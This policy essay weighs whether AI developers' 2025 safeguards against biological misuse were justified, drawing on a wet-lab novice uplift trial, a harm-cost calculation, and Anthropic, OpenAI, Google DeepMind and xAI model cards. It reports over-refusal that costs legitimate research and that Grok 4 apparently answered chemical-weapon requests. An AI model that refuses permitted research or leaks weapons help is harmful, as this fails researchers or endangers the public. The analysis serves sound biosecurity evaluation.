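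AISI is more positive about help at the bench. It reports that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard wet lab tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. However, AISI doesn't report the number of participants or any results for people without a model, so this does not establish uplift. Heavier users might also have succeeded more often because they were more persistent. In the eight-week trial, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, but the estimate was too imprecise to contradict AISI's finding.

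### Was the precaution unnecessary, or the trial too small?

One interpretation is that the models of mid-2025 were not dangerous in the way the developers feared. The trial matched the developers' scenario fairly well, because its novices had weeks to work and could consult a model as often as they liked. The upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task is just below 2.8, the uplift that Anthropic had treated as the limit of acceptable risk in its planning trial. The comparison is loose, because one figure measures harmless bench work and the other measures written plans for a weapon, but it suggests the models were safe.

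The conditions also made the work easier than a real project. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they attempted the stages separately. According to Active Site, the virus they made is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Only about one person in twenty could complete the core tasks under these conditions, so fewer would probably manage a real project in the same time.

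After learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

The other interpretation is that the trial was too small and too short to rule out risk from even those models, and that newer ones are more capable. Participants had at most 156 hours and could not study the tasks between sessions, whereas the attacker described in Anthropic's threshold has up to a year. The trial also measured the average novice, but a developer worried about catastrophe has to consider the most determined and capable people in a much larger population, and a trial of 77 volunteers provides little evidence about them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate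 of the worst case, partly because better tools and more practised users could change the outcome.

One of the trial's co-authors wrote in a personal post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that a trial like this measures both what a model can do and how well its users draw on it. People may be slow to learn how to use a new model, and other companies may need months to build useful tools around it. Nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect. The co-author still thought the risk from current models was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores.

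Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and many more have followed. How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why people failed. Much of the trouble in cloning came from wrong information, which a better model can correct. AISI found the same weakness in its tests of 2025 models, which could retrieve DNA sequences but struggled to assemble them in the right order. Better models will do less for someone who contaminates their cells through clumsy handling. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a marked improvement in cloning and little change elsewhere. Since cloning was one of the two core tasks that stopped most people, that alone could raise the number who finish.

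The two interpretations conflict less than they seem to. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase what an average novice could do in eight weeks. It is weak evidence on whether they provided a moderate benefit, and it cannot settle how much late-2026 models would help.

### Newer models and experienced users

No published wet lab trial appears to have tested 2026 models with novices, or any model with people who already have laboratory training. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. They made those forecasts just after learning that they had been too optimistic about 2025, and AI progress on written tests has often been faster than such forecasts predicted.

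Repeating the eight-week trial would be slow rather than expensive. The original cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year. Once a team has recruited participants, giving them another model to use adds little to the cost.

Trials with trained users may matter more than trials with novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and suggests that uplift may depend on what the user already knows, with experts in neighbouring fields using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The specialists who tested ChatGPT agent had expected much the same. Someone with bench experience can describe a failure accurately, spot a wrong reagent and make the correction. But such people are harder to recruit than students, and if the work is new, researchers also have to decide what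 counts as success.

The nearest evidence comes from an experiment that tested a model rather than its users. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a molecular cloning protocol over several rounds of laboratory work. In the eight-week trial of novices, cloning was the only task at which those with AI succeeded slightly less often than those without it.

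## Whether acting without proof was justified

A developer that waits for evidence like that of the eight-week trial before adding safeguards will have released several more models without them. Anthropic and OpenAI did not wait. Their reasons differed in detail but share a general argument:

1. A biological attack could do very great harm.
2. The available evidence cannot exclude the possibility that a model would give a novice meaningful help with one.
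3. The safeguards cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.
4. A developer should therefore apply them before anyone has proved that the model is dangerous.

Most of the dispute over the 2025 tests concerns the second premise, that developers could not rule out the risk. For Claude Opus 4, this premise rested on results too close to Anthropic's thresholds to count as a pass. But being unable to rule out a risk justifies very little by itself, since nobody can rule out that a chemistry textbook would help an attacker. Whether the safeguards were justified also depends on the size of the risk and the downsides of reducing it.

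### Harm avoided against cost

Safeguards are worth having when *g* × *h* × *s* is greater than *C*, where

- *g* is how much the model is expected to raise the share of science graduates who could make a dangerous virus in a laboratory, in percentage points,
- *h* is the extra harm per year that each point brings,
- *s* is the share of that harm the safeguards prevent, and
- *C* is what the safeguards cost per year.

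The best published basis for *h* is Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report for the research non-profit GovAI. It covers one threat, an individual or very small group that starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti imagines an AI model that coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, and raises the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza from 1 to 11 per cent. He estimates that this would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 to about 1 per cent and add 12,000 expected deaths a year, a harm he values at about $100 billion. If harm rises in proportion to laboratory success, each of the ten percentage points adds about $10 billion in expected harm a year.

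The other numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that in mid-2025 a developer saw a 10 per cent chance that its model would give the full ten-point rise and a 90 per cent chance that it would give none, so that *g* is 1. Suppose also that its safeguards would prevent a tenth of the harm and cost $200 million a year. For scale, TIME put Claude's annualised revenue in May 2025 at over $2 billion. The harm avoided is then 1 × $10 billion × 0.1, or $1 billion a year, five times the cost.

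A null result in the wet lab changes *g*. In the trial's pooled analysis, novices with AI were 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks as those without it (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The table applies those ratios to Righetti's starting figure of 1 per cent.

| Illustrative case | *g* (points) | Harm avoided per year | Compared with a cost of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1.00 | $1 billion | 5 times |
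| After it, central estimate | 0.32 | $320 million | 1.6 times |
| After it, lower limit | Below zero | None | Not worth the cost |
| After it, upper limit | 1.35 | $1.35 billion | 6.8 times |

On the central estimate, the trial cuts the safeguards' expected benefit by about two-thirds, leaving them just worth having. The trial makes a ten-point rise look very unlikely, but the developer in the example assumed an average rise of only one point, which the trial was too small to rule out.

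Harm would not rise in a straight line. When Righetti raises only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10 per cent, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year because other obstacles remain. His full scenario reaches 14,000 by also assuming that more people are willing to try and that twice as many biologists with doctorates are able to succeed. Multiplying out his central values shows that those biologists account for roughly an eighth of the added risk, and a trial with novices does not test them.

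The 2025 decisions are most fairly judged by the first row of the table, because neither company had the trial's results when it made them. A 10 per cent chance of a large effect was a reasonable assumption at the time, because the specialists who forecast the trial expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 points.

### Is the harm as large as the warnings suggest?

One objection to the first premise is that developers profit from alarm, because a model that might help build a weapon sounds impressive. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, observed that media reports about AI and biological risk often featured industry chief executives, and that this coverage later influenced policy. OpenAI issued its warning in June 2025, before it had rated any model High. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, wrote in Fortune that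 future models might enable people with no scientific background to make dangerous agents, which goes further than OpenAI's definition of a novice.

Publicity is a plausible motive for OpenAI's June warning, which required little of the company. It is a poor motive for the filters OpenAI put on ChatGPT agent a month later, which blocked paying customers' questions, irritated legitimate users and needed staff to run them. The filters are therefore better evidence that the company meant what it said. A self-interested warning can also be true, and the estimates of harm do not all come from developers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent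 if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

These estimates are still opinions, and they vary widely. Righetti's 90 per cent range for his scenario runs from about 1,000 deaths a year to 305,000. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed his model, and their median estimate was an increase of 6,000 deaths a year, half of his. Using their figure would halve every benefit in the table. The safeguards would still have looked worthwhile in 2025, with a benefit of $500 million against a cost of $200 million, but the central estimate of the benefit after the trial would fall to $160 million, below the cost.

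The reviewers included Kathleen Vogel, the sceptic who later advised the eight-week trial, and Rocco Casagrande of Deloitte, the firm that did much of Anthropic's testing. Few people know this field well, and many of them have worked for a developer, so wholly independent estimates are hard to get.

### Can the risk ever be excluded?

The second premise seems impossible to refute, because a test may have missed something when a model does badly on it, and more determined people might succeed where novices failed in a trial. A developer could use that reasoning to keep its safeguards indefinitely.

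The objection is partly right, because researchers can't run the decisive experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, explains that a study of real weapons work could violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers use harmless substitutes instead, so anyone who disputes a result can argue that the substitute was unrealistic. Governments also classify much of the relevant data.

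But a claim about uplift on a stated task can be tested. In the example above, the safeguards break even when AI makes success 1.2 times as likely. A trial that found no difference between its two groups would need about 3,300 people in each to put the upper end of the 95 per cent interval below 1.2, if 6.6 per cent of unaided novices succeeded, as in the eight-week trial. If half of them succeeded, it would need about 230 in each group. A developer could therefore get a usable answer by choosing tasks that many beginners can finish, though such tasks are less like the work that worries people.

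Righetti also shows that a developer can state in advance what result it is looking for. His laboratory threshold is a randomised trial in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who complete a full influenza protocol within three months. A well-run trial could fail to find that increase. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a threshold this clear in 2025.

The difficulty of proof can also lead to too little caution. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that when a threshold describes a finished weapon, a developer can conclude that its model falls short by naming a single missing step. Whether uncertainty leads to too much caution or too little depends on who has to prove what. The post proposes warning levels below the main threshold, based on measures such as how long people take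 to finish a task or how much correction they need. The developer would commit to a response before seeing the results. A precaution with such triggers could also have a stated condition for ending it, which would answer most of the objection.

### Are the safeguards worth their cost?

The third premise was easier to defend in May 2025 than it is now. Anthropic's first ASL-3 filters were narrow, and Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company didn't want to affect customers. By July 2026, Wintermute and colleagues had concluded that refusals impose "a real cost to legitimate research". They inferred from the wide differences between companies that there is no agreement on how much research is worth giving up for safety. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces the refusal test SecureBio used on 52 models, criticises both of the usual policies because refusing broad areas of biology censors useful science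 and a permissive approach may let through the information most open to misuse.

A developer therefore has to justify each set of safeguards separately. An argument that supported narrow filters on Claude Opus 4 does not automatically support diverting nearly every biology question, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Fable 5. In the illustrative comparison, a cost of $1 billion a year would have offset the entire benefit even before the trial.

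The value of *s* may be a bigger problem. If an attacker can switch to a comparable model without safeguards, protecting one model prevents little harm. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) made this point about misuse through developers' own services. A company only has to ensure that its model adds nothing to what people can get from open-weight models, stolen models and weakly protected models. If *s* were 1 per cent instead of 10, the benefit before the trial would have been $100 million, half the cost.

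The developers had anticipated this. Stein-Perlman quotes clauses from three safety policies:

- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.
- Anthropic may lower its requirements in that situation, but would then press the American government to regulate.
- Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which will protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

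One good reply is that the best closed models are usually some months ahead of the open ones, so during that time there may be no equally capable model without safeguards. Another is that early safeguards prepare a company for more dangerous models, as Anthropic and OpenAI both argued. That preparation may be most of the value of the 2025 safeguards, and the simple calculation leaves it out.

The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed thought collective action would work much better. They estimated that the yearly risk of a major epidemic would be 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought the risk would fall to 0.4 per cent if closed models had protections against misuse and the law required DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI. But no single developer can bring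 about both measures, and part of the reduction comes from screening by DNA sellers.

### Who decides, and how soon?

Even someone who accepts all three premises may object to letting the developer apply them. The thresholds are vague, the policies are voluntary, and TIME noted that breaking a policy carries no outside penalty except perhaps a damaged reputation. In a redacted public report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic argues that it meets a standard it wrote itself.

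Stein-Perlman points out that shortly before Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 security standard, it changed the standard so that it no longer covered attacks by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the model's weights. He presumes Anthropic could not have met the earlier version. He also complains that OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimised the security risks without saying which attackers it could keep out.

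This objection weakens the companies' assurances more than their decisions to act, which went against their commercial interests. Once a company has decided to act, it has a strong incentive to conclude that its protections are good enough, so outside checks would be most useful at that point. Anthropic (2026) now proposes something similar in its June framework for governments, which would require developers to engage external evaluators, disclose results and incidents, and answer to the government.

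The opposite complaint is that the developers acted too late. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) made this case a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3. It reported that GPT-4o had outperformed 53 per cent of the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached the 75th percentile. Both models were already in public use. The article argued that, because safeguards take months to build, developers should not wait for proof of a threat before starting work on them.

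The general argument supports this complaint because it doesn't depend on a model being the newest. The forecasting survey also supports it. Most of the experts surveyed did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. They forecast that reaching this milestone would increase the risk fivefold, yet OpenAI had placed o3 below High.

How much harm the delay risked is a separate question. AI Frontiers claimed that publicly available virology models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude", since they could give hundreds of millions of people the skills of a few hundred leading virologists. That assumes a person using the model can match a virologist in the laboratory, which the eight-week trial did not find. Even in Righetti's scenario, where the number of people able to make a known virus rises elevenfold, the yearly risk rises only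 sevenfold, because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try.

The complaint is most persuasive about preparation. Anthropic and OpenAI could have started building filters sooner, even though they could not have deployed good ones at short notice in early 2025.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Two other developers faced the same choice that summer. If the general argument is sound, models with similar capabilities should have had similar safeguards, whoever made them.

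Google DeepMind reached nearly the same position as Anthropic. Its safety framework defines a critical capability level for each kind of risk, and an alert threshold that a model should reach first. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it could help "a low-resourced actor" enough to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level without further study, so it released the model with extra safeguards as a precaution.

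Deep Think did better than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice set in the card, including ProtocolQA and an early version of the virology test, but troubleshooting scores were again secondary. The main reasons for the alert were the model's general capabilities and the opinions of eight internal and seven external experts, who had examined what a poorly resourced attacker would need at each stage. They thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process. But it did not reliably get people through all the key bottlenecks, and outside testers found occasional mistakes that only an expert would notice. Google DeepMind reported no trial with novices.

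Google DeepMind's safeguards also relied on the idea of sustained guidance, since the company expected an attacker to need many interactions with the model. An automated system reviews usage after the fact and passes suspicious cases to human specialists, who can have accounts disabled. Other measures act directly on the model's answers. The company also judged its own safeguards, with an internal council reviewing its case that they were enough.

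xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a different route. It released Grok 4 in July without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported, and for at least a month outsiders could not see how it had tested the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, then gave some of the highest troubleshooting scores any developer had published:

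| Test | Grok 4 through the developer interface | Grok 4 on the web | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 60% | 71% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-bench (finding faults in laboratory protocols) | 47% | 44% | 38.4% |

xAI called this superhuman performance. The virology comparison is looser than it looks, because the experts' 22.1 per cent comes from the whole test, in which about two-thirds of the questions include an image, and xAI left those questions out. The scores for the same reason say little about whether Grok 4 was better than o3 or Claude Opus 4.

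In response, xAI put what it called "narrow, topically-focused filters" on all its products to block detailed help with the critical steps in making biological weapons. It did not say whether Grok 4 had crossed a danger threshold or whether it could rule that out. It judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low with its safeguards in place, and noted that high scores do not necessarily mean higher risk. That is a defensible reading of the tests, but it is in some tension with the model card's claim elsewhere, citing Brent and McKelvey, that frontier models significantly lower the barrier to creating biological weapons.

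| Model | Developer's finding | Main protections against misuse | Stein-Perlman's view of the published evidence for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the threshold | Real-time classifiers, monitoring, account removal | Decent, but not a full safety case |
| ChatGPT agent, gpt-5-thinking | Treated as High without definitive evidence | Automated checks on answers, monitoring, bans | Decent, but not a full safety case |
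| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided | Measures on answers, monitoring, account limits | Almost no information |
| Grok 4 | None stated | Input filters and refusal instructions | Unclear and doubtful |

Similar skill did lead to similar kinds of protection, and all four companies announced filters within three months of one another. The filters' strength is much harder to compare. Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making a chemical weapon, though he acknowledged that xAI might have chosen narrow filters that work well for what they cover. Security differed too. He found Google DeepMind's claim to meet its own modest standard credible, but xAI's claim that it could stop motivated criminals from stealing its model very implausible.

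A model's skill was also a poor predictor of whether it got heightened safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the virologists' average but, like o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, was released without them. Each protected model was its developer's most powerful at the time. This is consistent with a rule of protecting the most powerful models first, which is easier to apply than a rule based on test scores but is a weaker indicator of danger. xAI has since widened its testing, and its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes the open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

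### What outside observers were judging

Outsiders' opinions of the 2025 decisions conflict less than they appear to, because some people were judging whether the evidence showed danger, some whether the companies were right to act, and some whether the safeguards were any good.

| Observer | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Peppin and colleagues, December 2024 | Evidence | No immediate risk shown, and better studies needed |
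| AI Frontiers, April 2025 | Conclusion | Developers should already have acted |
| Epoch AI, June 2025 | Evidence and conclusion | Evidence not strong, but ASL-3 largely justified |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025 | Conclusion and safeguards | Right to act, and a promising design |
| Stein-Perlman, August 2025 | Safeguards | Reasonable at two companies, poorly documented at two |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | Evidence, and safeguards in general | Mixed evidence, imperfect safeguards |
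| Wintermute and colleagues, July 2026 | Safeguards | Too much legitimate research refused |

Peppin and colleagues, writing five months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, were the most sceptical. The group included researchers from Stanford, MIT, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. They reviewed the published studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The studies that compared using a model with using the internet had found no statistically significant benefit, except Anthropic's, which found a minor benefit of unclear significance. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, and urged researchers to study every step from the idea of an attack to the release of a biological agent, including the materials, skills and facilities required.

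They treated laboratory troubleshooting as a separate possibility with hardly any research behind it. Their main example was OpenAI's assessment of its o1 models, in which the company dismissed the danger from non-experts on the grounds that a model cannot replace hands-on skill. Their review shows that almost nobody had checked whether troubleshooting help was harmless, so it gives no reason to think that it was. They also wrote that dismissing the possibility of AI-assisted biological harm "would be irresponsible".

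Peppin and colleagues open their conclusion with Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a sensible standard for believing that a model is dangerous. The argument for precaution requires less evidence, because it concerns what to do while nobody knows whether it is, and a person can hold both views. Peppin and colleagues would disagree with the developers mainly if the safeguards were expensive, or if attention to language models drew effort away from the specialised biological tools that they thought deserved more scrutiny.

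The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an official verdict, but it does not say whether any of the decisions was right. It describes those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as precautionary and omits xAI's. It finds that models match or beat experts on many tests, but that their effect on real risk remains substantially uncertain because of material obstacles and the difficulty of running trials. It also considers it unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the danger.

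Its account of the evidence has two weaknesses as a basis for judging the 2025 decisions. It lists Anthropic's planning trial as a "real-world uplift study", although the participants only wrote plans. It also went to press before the eight-week trial's results came out, and mentions them only as forthcoming. The null result would probably have made its assessment of help at the bench more cautious. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had called the evidence "limited and contested" in October 2025.

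Experts have since become more worried about the trend. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, cites a statement that scientists agreed on at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in London in April. The scientists warned that AI's improving performance at tasks such as designing pathogens is lowering the expertise needed for misuse. Their example, pathogen design, is done on a computer, and the evidence of uplift has always been stronger for such work than for troubleshooting at the bench.
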